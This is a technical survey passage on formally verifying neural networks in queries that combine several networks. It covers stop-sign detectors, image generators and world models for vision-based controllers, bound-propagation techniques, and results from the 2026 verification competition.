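Strict inequalities cause a similar problem. The negation of f ≥ 0.4 is f < 0.4, but some solvers accept only "less than or equal to". Using f ≤ 0.4 instead is safe for proofs, because an unsatisfiable result also rules out f < 0.4, but it can produce false counterexamples. If the one-neuron controller had to output at least 0.5, the property would be true, but the solver could still return the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1, which satisfies g ≥ 0.5 and f ≤ 0.5.

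DNNF instead lowers the constant to the next lower number that the computer can represent. This works if f can only take such values. If the solver treats f as a real number, a violation could lie in the tiny gap between the two constants.

Rounding makes such boundary cases hard to judge in any format. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample had to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output missed the output constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to mark another tool's "unsat" as wrong.

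### Two objections to merging

Roy and colleagues object that merging networks prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the system does not run the merged file.

When a property compares f on two inputs from the same range, each neuron has the same bounds in both copies of f before the solver considers how the inputs are related. The solver could therefore compute these bounds once and share them between the copies.

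The merged file differs from the deployed files, and this affects every property, including the stop-sign rule. Merging can change the order in which numbers are added and rounded, and building the scaling into a layer changes the weights. The software that reads the merged file can also introduce errors. In tests by Alberti and colleagues, Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to three true ACAS Xu properties after CAISAR had added the scaling to the graph. They found that the interface and Marabou itself were inconsistent, and reported this to Marabou's developers.

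An engineer can catch a false counterexample by running the original networks on it. DNNV reruns the network on every counterexample, and for the stop-sign rule the engineer would run f and g separately on the same image. An "unsat" answer comes with no image to test, so the engineer cannot check it this way, and the proof about the merged network applies to the deployed networks only if the merging was correct.

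## Using a generator to define the inputs a proof covers

A detector selects the relevant images from all possible combinations of pixel values. Engineers can instead produce the relevant images with a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Some of these numbers may describe the scene, such as the car's distance from a stop sign, the camera's angle or the height of the sun. Others, called latent variables, have no preassigned meaning, and training determines what they change in the image.

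The stop-sign rule can therefore take two forms:

- with a detector g: for every image x, if g(x) ≥ 0.5 then f(x) = decelerate
- with a generator G: for every z in Z, f(G(z)) = decelerate

Z gives a range for each number, for instance 5 to 50 metres for the distance and 0 to 90 degrees for the height of the sun. The generator form covers all images that G can produce from those ranges, whereas the detector form covers all images that the detector accepts.

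### What the two forms cover and miss

In the generator form, the output of G is the input of f, so the query is a serial composition. The solver searches over the few numbers in z instead of thousands of pixels. The generator also makes it possible to state the right answer. If an engineer sets the distance to 12 metres, a network h that estimates distances should output about 12 for the resulting image. A property can therefore limit the error of h, for example to 0.25 metres:

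for every distance d in the range, |h(G(d)) − d| < 0.25

A generator with few inputs reaches only a thin slice of the possible images. The one-neuron networks from the previous section show what this can hide. Both read two pixels between 0 and 1. The detector accepts an image when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the controller computes f = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5). The property that f is at least 0.6 on every accepted image fails at (0.5, 1). Now take this generator, with z between 0 and 1:

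G(z) = (1, 0.5 + z/2)

The detector accepts every image that G produces, and f is 1.5 on all of them, so the property holds in its generator form. The accepted images form a triangle, and G produces only one of its edges. The proof is correct but does not cover the image on which f fails.

| | Detector | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | All that the detector accepts | All that the generator can produce from Z |
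| Real scenes left out | Signs that the detector misses | Signs that the generator cannot reproduce |
| Unreal images included | Noise that the detector accepts | Distorted scenes that the generator produces |
| What the solver varies | Every pixel | The few numbers in z |
| A counterexample | An image | The numbers in z and the image they produce |

A property can also use both. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, give the general form

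for every z in Z, if P(G(z)) then Q(f(G(z)))

If P is a stop-sign detector, the property does not apply to generated images in which the detector finds no sign. The autoencoder predicate of Xie and colleagues is also close to a generator, because the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds the image is a generator.

### Early work on digits and lane markings

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, wanted to check a classifier on more than a finite list of test images. For each digit c they trained a generator G_c as part of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that it mistakes for real. They call a classifier C δ-correct if, for each digit c and a random z,

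C(G_c(z)) = c with probability at least 1 − δ

Their stronger property, (ε, δ)-robustness, also requires the right answer for all nearby values of z:

C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z, with probability at least 1 − δ

Fijalkow and Gupta estimated correctness by sampling. All eight of their classifiers scored above 99% on the usual 10,000 test images. On images from a GAN trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, they scored between 92.8% and 97.7%. The generator may have caused some of the errors. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the digits were unrecognisable or misidentified.

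Estimating robustness would have taken too long. A verifier took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes to check the neighbourhood of a single z, and a decent estimate needs tens of thousands of such checks. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for violations instead and found them in less than a minute.

They also tested how much the results depend on the generator by training two GANs in the same way on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit. The two GANs gave nearly the same results, so the particular training images mattered little, but two GANs of the same design could still omit the same kinds of digit. The kind of training data can matter more. One classifier scored 98.9% with a GAN trained on ordinary digits and 92.8% with the GAN trained on altered ones.

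A year later, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used a generator in actual proofs. Their network h estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels, and trained G to reproduce each picture from the car's distance d and its angle θ to the line. The property was

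for every d and θ in the cell, |h(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

They divided the range of positions and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians. The solver proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. This took 208 hours, although h had only 64 hidden neurons. Each counterexample gives a distance and an angle, so an engineer can put the simulated car in that position and take a new picture.

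In another experiment, Serrano and colleagues added gaps of varying width to the painted line. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained to keep its compressed numbers close to a normal distribution. Its decoder, the half that rebuilds images, can therefore generate images from new values of those numbers. One latent variable came to control the width of the gap. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the solver proved the property for 89 of 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided.

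### An aircraft that steers by generated images

Accurate answers on single images do not show that a vehicle stays safe, because every action changes what the camera records next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a whole loop of camera, network and aircraft. The aircraft taxis along a runway, and its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The loop has three steps:

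1. The generator turns p, θ and two latent variables into a picture of the runway.
2. The network under verification estimates p and θ from the picture, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ.
3. The equations of motion give the next state:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxiing speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and Δt is the time step. The combined network has four inputs instead of the picture's 128 pixels.

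Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause, and the equations then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this from cell to cell showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, if the heading error is reasonably small. If the error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

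These guarantees depended on several simplifications. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original pictures were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, whereas the network received 8 × 16 grey pixels. Verifiers could not easily handle the GAN's generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the ends often produced flawed pictures. All the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

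### Fog, clothes and faces

A generator can also describe changes to one real photograph. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained VAEs to reproduce effects such as fog, blur and rotation. For a correctly classified image x₀, the property covers the set

S(x₀) = { G(x₀, μ(x₀) + zσ(x₀)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

The networks μ and σ compute the centre and spread of the latent variables for x₀. A larger δ allows stronger changes. The classifier must give every image in S(x₀) the same class as x₀. This requirement has the same form as local robustness, but with S(x₀) in place of the small box of pixel values around x₀.

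Wu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each effect they took 100 correctly classified images and counted the proofs. These are some of the results:

| Effect | Images | Proofs at δ = 0.1 | Proofs at δ = 0.2 | Proofs at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear | Digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | Digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
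| Blur | Photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog | Photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because each VAE has its own scale for z. A δ of 0.1 might produce a barely visible change in brightness with one VAE but a clear rotation with another. To interpret "84 proofs at δ = 0.1", an engineer has to look at how much fog G adds at that setting.

Toledo and colleagues placed a VAE's decoder in front of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. One of their 20 properties requires that whenever the network classifies an image as "sneaker", it also ranks "sandal" above "shirt". They ran four attack programs and three verifiers, with and without the decoder. Without it, the attacks' counterexamples looked like random noise, and the verifiers' had little recognisable structure. With the decoder, most counterexamples looked somewhat like clothes, and a few were clearly boots,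 trousers or sandals.

Toledo and colleagues measured the difference by how well a larger VAE could reconstruct each counterexample. The median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. However, counterexamples made with the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests that the measure favours the smooth images VAEs produce. The counterexamples are still better evidence than the two pictures in the 2022 study of NeSAL, because Toledo and colleagues compared many of them, from seven tools.

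The smaller set of inputs also made some proofs possible. None of the verifiers could prove any of the properties over all pixel values, but nnenum reported 25 proofs with the decoder. That count must include repeated runs, because there were only 20 properties and each verifier ran five times on each.

In these runs, the decoder had two latent variables, each allowed to range within three standard deviations of zero. That box contains about 99.5% of z values drawn from a normal distribution. The proof therefore covers about 99.5% of the decoder's random outputs, but not necessarily 99.5% of clothing photographs. A VAE might also assign a common garment to a z outside the box. *VeriFlow* (2024) addresses this with a flow model, a type of generator that can also run backwards and compute how likely an image is. Users can then restrict a property to the most likely images. On the digit networks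 in its tests, the verifiers ERAN and Marabou both finished within seconds, although Marabou took up to 70 times as long.

Realistic generators are often large, and each of their neurons adds to the query. To avoid this, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, left the decoder out. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a family that includes VAEs and GANs.) They split f into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into an answer. They then trained a small invertible network e that turns the features into latent variables. The verifier starts from a set of latent values, runs e backwards to get the features, and checks only the later layers:

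for every z in Z, f_late(e⁻¹(z)) = c

One experiment used 100 queries about a network that classifies the sex of people in photographs. Each query covered the values of z on a line between two images, such as a face and the same face turned the other way. With a large decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier proved none of the queries, found 42 counterexamples and left 58 undecided. With the smallest decoder, it proved 61 queries, in about seven seconds each on average, and found 39 counterexamples. With the invertible network, it proved 99, in 0.4 seconds each, and found one counterexample. When the classifier was ResNet18, a much larger network, the verifier proved 94 to 96 of 100 queries about traffic signs.

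The 99 proofs with the invertible network cover different inputs from the test the classifier failed with a decoder, even for the same two photographs, because each arrangement has its own latent variables. The proofs also concern features, which people cannot inspect as they would a picture. Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify the classifier only along a straight line or while a few latent variables varied. When all the latent variables could vary together by up to 0.01, they proved fewer than 10% of the queries.

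### Emergency braking in 2026

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has the most advanced results. It studies a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network uses a 32 × 32 pixel camera image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states form a grid of 10,000 cells covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

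Cai and colleagues had introduced this problem with a GAN that produces grey images. They proved that the car stops safely from 2,669 cells, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues used the same GAN and decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in 3,464. They obtained more than half of the proofs by working backwards from collisions to compute which states could lead to one, then showing that the car never enters those states. The whole grid took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

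Most of the crashes provide little information about the networks. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. Repeating this calculation for every speed shows that in nearly a third of the grid, the car is too close to the obstacle for any controller to avoid it.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network trained to predict the camera image for a given state. An earlier world model, used for this purpose in 2025, produced only one image per state, so a proof covered no variation in lighting. The new model has one latent variable, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A GAN's latent variables have no such meaning. The grey GAN has four, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can tell from those ranges which conditions a proof covers.

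The world model has about 29,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number in the colour GAN from the earlier work. Its images were closer to new frames from the simulator, with a structural similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the GAN, where 1 means identical. The comparison favours the world model because it received the height of the sun in each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range.

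With the world model, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. It left three cells undecided, and Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed the other 1,822. To get these results, they had to simplify the network that estimates distance, because the original used attention, a mechanism that lets every part of an image influence every other part and that verifiers handle poorly. In tests on a small part of the grid, 10 hours of computing produced 120 proofs for a simpler network and 10 for an attention network of the original size. But the simpler network was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

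In the verified system, the sun may be at a different height at every step, so the proofs cover sequences in which noon turns to dusk within a twentieth of a second. A reported crash may depend on such an unrealistic jump. Apart from the sun, only the car's distance and speed vary. The model leaves out rain, other vehicles and dirt on the lens, and every training image came from one simulated town.

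### When the generator is wrong

A generator can omit real scenes or produce unreal ones. If G never produces a snow-covered stop sign, a proof does not cover such signs. If it produces a shapeless red patch, the solver may report a counterexample that would never occur on a road. Toledo and colleagues therefore say that a search for counterexamples needs a generator that produces only realistic images, while a proof needs one that omits none of them. They describe GANs as generally producing sharper images but being more likely to omit some scenes, and VAEs as more complete but producing blurrier images.

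Researchers can measure some of the omissions. For each training image x with state s, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest picture that the generator can produce for that state:

distance(x) = the smallest value of ‖G(z, s) − x‖ over all z in Z

They call the share of training images within a chosen distance the generator's recall. Measuring it exposed a fault in another small generator they had trained, which produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line. But recall cannot show that the generator misses a scene if the training images lack it too. Two images a small distance apart can also differ in an important way, because a faraway stop sign may fill only a few pixels.

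Another remedy is to add a margin of r around every generated image:

for every z in Z and every image x, if x is within r of G(z) at every pixel then Q(f(x))

If every real image lies within r of a generated one, the proof covers all the real images. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that supports this approach for VAEs. If training has gone well enough, with high probability some z no larger than α produces an image within β of the real foggy photograph. The number β would be a natural choice for r if both are measured with the same distance.

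In the two-pixel example, a margin of 0.4 lets x₁ fall to 0.6. The controller's output is still at least 0.7, so the property holds. A margin of 0.5 includes the point (0.5, 1), which violates the property. Too small a margin can therefore miss a fault, but a large one brings back unrealistic images. It also makes every pixel a variable again, which gives 3,072 variables for a 32 × 32 colour image. Katz and colleagues left combining generated variation with pixel noise to future work.

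Wu and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that engineers can examine each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator failed. If the generator failed, it probably needs more training data of that kind. Part of this check can be automated. Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded each counterexample into an image and ran the full classifier on it. The classifier was wrong on only 34% of the faces, compared with 85% of the traffic signs. By searching near each counterexample that the classifier got right, they raised these figures to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

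Checking counterexamples cannot reveal omitted scenes, since the solver returns only images that G can produce. Tests without the generator may reveal some of them. Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once with the flight simulator's pictures and once with generated ones. The paths were similar, and in both cases the aircraft stayed on the runway and moved towards the centre.

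## What extra networks cost a solver

Adding a detector to a query makes the query harder to solve. The detector's neurons multiply the number of cases that a complete verifier may have to check. The outputs of the detector and the network under verification also depend on the same image, but a verifier that computes bounds for each network separately does not account for this.

### From 2^30 cases to 2^60

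A ReLU is undecided if its input is negative for some permitted images and positive for others. A query with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2^k cases, because each one can be on or off. When Xie and colleagues checked property P1 on handwritten digits, the classifier f and the detector g each had 30 hidden neurons. The classifier alone has up to 2^30 cases, about a billion, but the product query has up to 2^60, about 10^18. Checking every case at a million a second would take about 18 minutes for the classifier and more than 36,000 years for the product query.

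The numbers multiply because any case of f may occur together with any case of g. Two separate queries would have at most 2^30 + 2^30 = 2^31 cases in total, but they could not show how the two networks respond to the same image.

Two conditions that are each easy to satisfy can be hard to satisfy together. SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, is built from logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. According to Ladner and colleagues, half of each network computes whether the formula is true, assuming every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the other half checks that assumption. In a common encoding, "not C" becomes 1 − C, and a clause holds if its three terms add up to at least 1. Setting every input to 0.5 then satisfies every clause, and setting every input to 0 passes the check. Meeting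 both conditions at once means solving the original formula, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

### Why solvers check far fewer cases

The worst case is rare in practice. In the 2022 experiments on traffic signs, the two networks for P1 had 51 hidden neurons in total, so each query had up to 2^51 cases. The solver proved all 50 of these properties on a laptop processor, each within 30 minutes. Checking all 2^51 cases in that time would have required checking more than a trillion a second.

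One reason is that bound propagation decides many neurons. If it shows that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the solver never has to split on that ReLU. Bound propagation can decide more neurons when the set of inputs is smaller.

A solver can also discard many cases together. In the earlier example with one neuron per network, the detector and the controller are

g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5)

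with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property is that f is at least 0.4 whenever g is at least 0.5. Both neurons are undecided, which allows four cases. If the solver splits on the detector first, the "off" case gives g = 0, so the detector cannot fire and the state of the controller doesn't matter. In the "on" case, the detector fires only if x₁ is at least 0.5, which means that the controller's neuron is on. Two cases are therefore enough. NeuralSAT, a verifier that borrows methods from general logic solvers, also records combinations of neuron states that it has ruled out, so that it does not have to examine them again.

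Many combinations never occur for any input. If n neurons in a single layer all read the same d inputs, the number of on-off combinations that can occur is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 60 neurons and five inputs, this is about 6 million instead of 10^18. With 60 or more inputs, all 2^60 combinations can occur. Deeper networks follow more complicated formulas, but this contrast helps to explain why a query with a generator, which has only a few inputs, can be much easier than one that ranges over every pixel.

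When the networks have few inputs, a solver can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Splitting each of five inputs into eight ranges gives 32,768 boxes, regardless of the number of neurons. For a 256-pixel image, even two ranges per pixel would give 2^256 boxes, which is too many to check.

The number of undecided neurons affects how hard a network is to verify, even when the function stays the same. The Relusplitter benchmark mixes original networks with versions rewritten to have more undecided neurons but compute the same outputs. In 2026, the two leading verifiers settled all 120 queries, while SuperSimple, which does not split cases, settled 52.

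### Separate bounds lose the shared input

Interval arithmetic puts the example's detector output g between 0 and 1 and the controller output f between 0 and 1.5. Both ranges are exact, but they are not enough to prove the property, because they allow g = 1 together with f = 0. No input produces that pair, since the detector fires only if x₁ is at least 0.5 and f is zero only if x₁ is at most 0.25.

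A verifier can recover this connection by expressing its bounds in terms of the inputs. The triangle relaxation of the detector's neuron gives

g ≤ (x₁ + x₂) / 2

so g ≥ 0.5 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. This is still too weak. The point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 satisfies it, and there the relaxation allows g = 0.5 and f = 0, although the real detector outputs zero. After a split on the detector's neuron, the "on" case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which is enough to complete the proof.

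Interval arithmetic can also prove the property if the verifier keeps halving the range of x₁. When x₁ is at least 0.5, f is at least 0.5, which proves the property for that half. When x₁ is at most 0.25, g is at most 0.25 and the detector does not fire. The verifier has to split the range between 0.25 and 0.5 several more times.

| Method | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no splitting | 1 | Undecided |
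| Intervals, halving the range of x₁ | 6 | Proved |
| Triangle relaxation, no splitting | 1 | Undecided |
| Triangle relaxation, splitting the detector's neuron | 2 | Proved |

When the networks share only one input, a verifier can easily split that input's range into six pieces. An image detector and a driving network share every pixel, so halving the input ranges quickly becomes impractical, and the verifier depends on bounds that preserve the connection between the two networks.

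The antecedent can also shrink the set of inputs. If the detector's neuron is on and must output at least 0.5, both x₁ and x₂ have to be at least 0.5. The verifier can then discard three quarters of the square, and in the remaining quarter even interval arithmetic shows that f is at least 0.5.

α,β-CROWN gained a method of this kind in 2025, called Clip-and-Verify. It removes parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample and uses what remains to tighten the bounds on neurons. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include the developers' report that it can cut both the size of the problem and the running time by over 50% when verifying the neural Lyapunov functions that certify a system's stability. The figure comes from the tool's own team and concerns a single kind of query, but neural predicates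 create the same opportunity whenever the condition that the detector fires excludes much of the input set.

### Bounds in a chain of networks

Errors in the bounds can also grow when one network feeds another. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the first network output

a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z)

The second network computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1). Since a + b equals |z|, which is at most 1, c is always zero.

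Interval arithmetic puts a and b each between 0 and 1. Their sum could then be 2, so c could be as high as 1. The same thing happens if an engineer verifies the networks one after the other and passes only the ranges of a and b to the second. The triangle relaxation, written in terms of z, gives

a ≤ (1 + z)/2 and b ≤ (1 − z)/2

Adding these cancels z and leaves a + b ≤ 1, so c is zero. No splitting is needed.

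Representations that keep such connections are called relational. A zonotope, for example, writes each value as a sum of shared symbols plus some error. In this example it would use

a = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

b = −0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

where the error terms e₁ and e₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The sum is 0.5 + 0.25(e₁ + e₂), which is again at most 1. The symbol z can appear in the values of any number of networks, so the method works for networks in parallel as well as in series. PyRAT's developers say that relational zonotopes allowed their tool to handle the new queries with several networks and inputs in 2026. They do not compare it with a version that lacks them, so the size of the gain is unclear.

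A control loop is a chain that passes through the outside world, and the same loss can occur at every step. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = x/2, and the next state is x − u. The next state is then x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier keeps only the range of u, it computes a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because it includes cases where the controller pushes in the wrong direction.

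*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* addresses this problem with composition and unrolling. Composition puts the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, so the verifier can relate the next state directly to the current one. Unrolling joins several time steps in the same way.

Unrolling matters even if the bounds for each step are exact. Suppose two state variables start at p and q, both between −1 and 1, and each step replaces them with their sum and difference. After two steps, the variables are 2p and 2q, which lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that stores only a range for each variable gets −2 to 2 after the first step and −4 to 4 after the second. Analysing both steps together gives the correct range.

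Each additional step needs another copy of every network. Two 30-neuron networks unrolled over three steps have 180 neurons and up to 2^180 cases. More steps give tighter bounds but a larger query, so an engineer has to balance the two.

### Generators that end in a sigmoid

ReLU networks have the advantage that splitting eventually makes the relaxation exact. This is not true of the sigmoid function, which many image generators use in their last layer to keep pixel values between 0 and 1:

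σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A sigmoid curve has no straight pieces, so no finite number of linear cases describes it exactly. A generator also needs one sigmoid per output value. The generators in Wu and colleagues' study had 784 sigmoids for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs.

Earlier verifiers enclosed each sigmoid between simple bounds and stopped if those bounds were too loose for a proof. Wu and colleagues instead tighten the bounds only where a false counterexample shows that they need to:

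1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask a solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, the property is proved.
4. If there is one, check whether its values lie on the real sigmoid curves.
5. If they do, report it. If not, add bounds that exclude it and return to step 2.

Suppose that the input to a sigmoid ranges from −2 to 2 and the solver returns the point x = 0, y = 0.65. The true value is σ(0) = 0.5, so this counterexample is false. The verifier can exclude it with an upper bound made of two straight segments:

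y ≤ 0.5 + 0.19x if x ≤ 0

y ≤ 0.5 + 0.25x if x > 0

Both segments stay on or above the curve throughout the range, so the proof remains sound. Wu and colleagues show that two segments are always enough to exclude such a false point.

The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Bounds with several segments create new cases, so adding too many can slow the solver. Enclosing every sigmoid finely from the start made the method much slower.

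To measure the gain, they searched for the largest variation δ that each method could prove harmless, with 20 minutes per query. These are the averages over 100 images for one digit classifier and one photograph classifier:

| Images and effect | Linear bounds only | Splitting the ReLUs | Splitting and refining the sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shear | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Photographs, fog | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |

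Splitting the ReLUs accounts for most of the improvement. Refining the sigmoids raised the provable δ by a further 5% to 13% across all ten combinations of generator and classifier. Average times rose by a factor of 2 to 18, partly because queries with a larger δ are harder.

Refinement helped more on some ordinary robustness queries about sigmoid networks, which involved no generator. Wu and colleagues started from PRIMA, a method that computes tighter bounds by considering neurons in groups. On one network, refinement raised the number of proofs from 57 to 96, while the average time rose from 136 to 324 seconds. On the other three networks, it added between 7 and 13 proofs.

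### When the networks are nearly the same

Some properties compare two copies of one network, or a network with a compressed version of itself. The `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` keywords in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a solver share bounds between such networks. Roy and colleagues do not measure how much time this saves, and sharing does not tighten the bounds or remove cases.

Differential verification does tighten them. It bounds the difference between corresponding neurons instead of subtracting two separate ranges. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and compare

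f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(0.9x)

Bounding f and g separately puts f between 0 and 1 and g between 0 and 0.9, which only shows that f − g is between −0.9 and 1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by only 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

The same reasoning extends through a deeper network. Let a and a′ be the values that enter a layer in the two networks, and W and W′ the layer's weights. If the added constants are the same, the results differ by

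Wa − W′a′ = W(a − a′) + (W − W′)a′

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both are small if compression changed the network only slightly. ReluDiff was an early tool for this kind of verification.

This helps little with the stop-sign rule, because a driving network and a detector have no corresponding neurons to compare. It could help with properties that use a reference network, such as P3, which requires two networks to give nearly the same scores. Even then, it is poorly suited to separately trained networks, because their neurons may not correspond even when their layers have the same sizes.

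### Dividing the proof between the networks

The number of cases would add instead of multiply if the solver could check each network on its own. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume-guarantee reasoning, an established way to divide proofs about software. To prove a property P of a system with two components, an engineer chooses an assumption A and proves two claims:

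- one component satisfies "if A then P"
- the other component guarantees A

For the one-neuron detector and controller, A could be x₁ ≥ 0.5. The first query proves that x₁ is at least 0.5 whenever the detector fires. The second proves that f is at least 0.4 whenever x₁ is at least 0.5. Neither query contains both networks, so if each network had 30 neurons, the worst case would fall from 2^60 to 2^31.

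The hard part is finding a suitable A. In the chain with outputs a and b, the assumption that both are at most 1 is true but too weak, because it allows a = b = 1, which would give c = 1. The assumption a + b ≤ 1 works.

For the stop-sign rule, A would have to hold for every image on which the detector fires, and be strong enough that the driving network brakes on every image that satisfies it. A could describe stop signs inexactly, but it would still be a formula over pixels, and such formulas are hard to write, which is why the rule uses a detector. Choosing "the detector fires" as A would only put the detector back into the second query.

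According to the 2018 paper, the main challenge is choosing the assumptions, which some methods can construct automatically by learning or repeated refinement. Ladner and colleagues cite a paper on assume-guarantee reasoning for neural networks among the work behind NeuralSAT. Automation suits hidden layers best, where a program can test candidate formulas that no engineer would think to write.

### Merged queries in the 2026 competition

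Five benchmarks in the competition's main track consist of several components merged into one network:

- **cGAN:** a generator draws a car at a given distance, and a second network has to estimate that distance correctly from the picture.
- **LinearizeNN:** a generator draws a taxiway, and a controller's output has to stay close to a linear formula.
- **Dist Shift:** a generator shears a handwritten digit, and a classifier has to recognise it.
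- **cersyve:** a neural safety certificate has to satisfy its conditions for a given controller and system.
- **LSNC-ReLU:** a Lyapunov function has to show that a quadrotor drone is stable, with one network as the controller and another as the model of the drone's motion.

The extended track added two benchmarks, here called Isomorphic and Monotonic, about related ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. The number of queries is under each benchmark's name. A dash means a tool has no listed result, because it either did not enter or ran out of time on every query. The counts exclude answers that the organisers marked as wrong.

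| Tool | cGAN (21) | LinearizeNN (60) | Dist Shift (72) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | Isomorphic (50) | Monotonic (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 + 12 | 59 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 6 + 6 | 68 + 12 | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 |
| Vibecheck | 8 + 12 | 59 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 6 + 6 | 68 + 12 | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 |
| PyRAT | 8 + 11 | 59 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 5 + 6 | 0 + 8 | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 + 12 | 59 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 6 + 6 | – | – | – |
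| NNV | 0 + 11 | 59 + 1 | 49 + 8 | 1 + 4 | 0 + 9 | – | 0 + 50 |
| CORA | 0 + 7 | 59 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 5 + 6 | – | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 |
| Bright | – | 59 + 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| n2v | 0 + 6 | 53 + 1 | 64 + 8 | 0 + 6 | – | – | – |
| SuperSimple | – | 14 + 1 | 53 + 8 | 0 + 6 | – | – | – |
| ACT | – | – | 64 + 1 | 3 + 6 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 0 + 1 | 59 + 1 | – | 0 + 3 | – | – | – |
| SobolBox | 9 + 10 | 59 + 1 | 0 + 8 | 0 + 6 | – | – | – |

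The table omits Agate, which settled none of these queries. SobolBox's "proofs" rely on sampling and are not sound. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second overall, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Merging networks does not by itself make a problem too hard for current verifiers. Nine tools settled every instance of LinearizeNN, and six settled every instance of Dist Shift, whose generator has the sigmoid layer that caused so much trouble in 2022. Good bounds were enough to prove most of the true properties in Dist Shift, since SuperSimple proved 53 of the 64 without splitting any cases.

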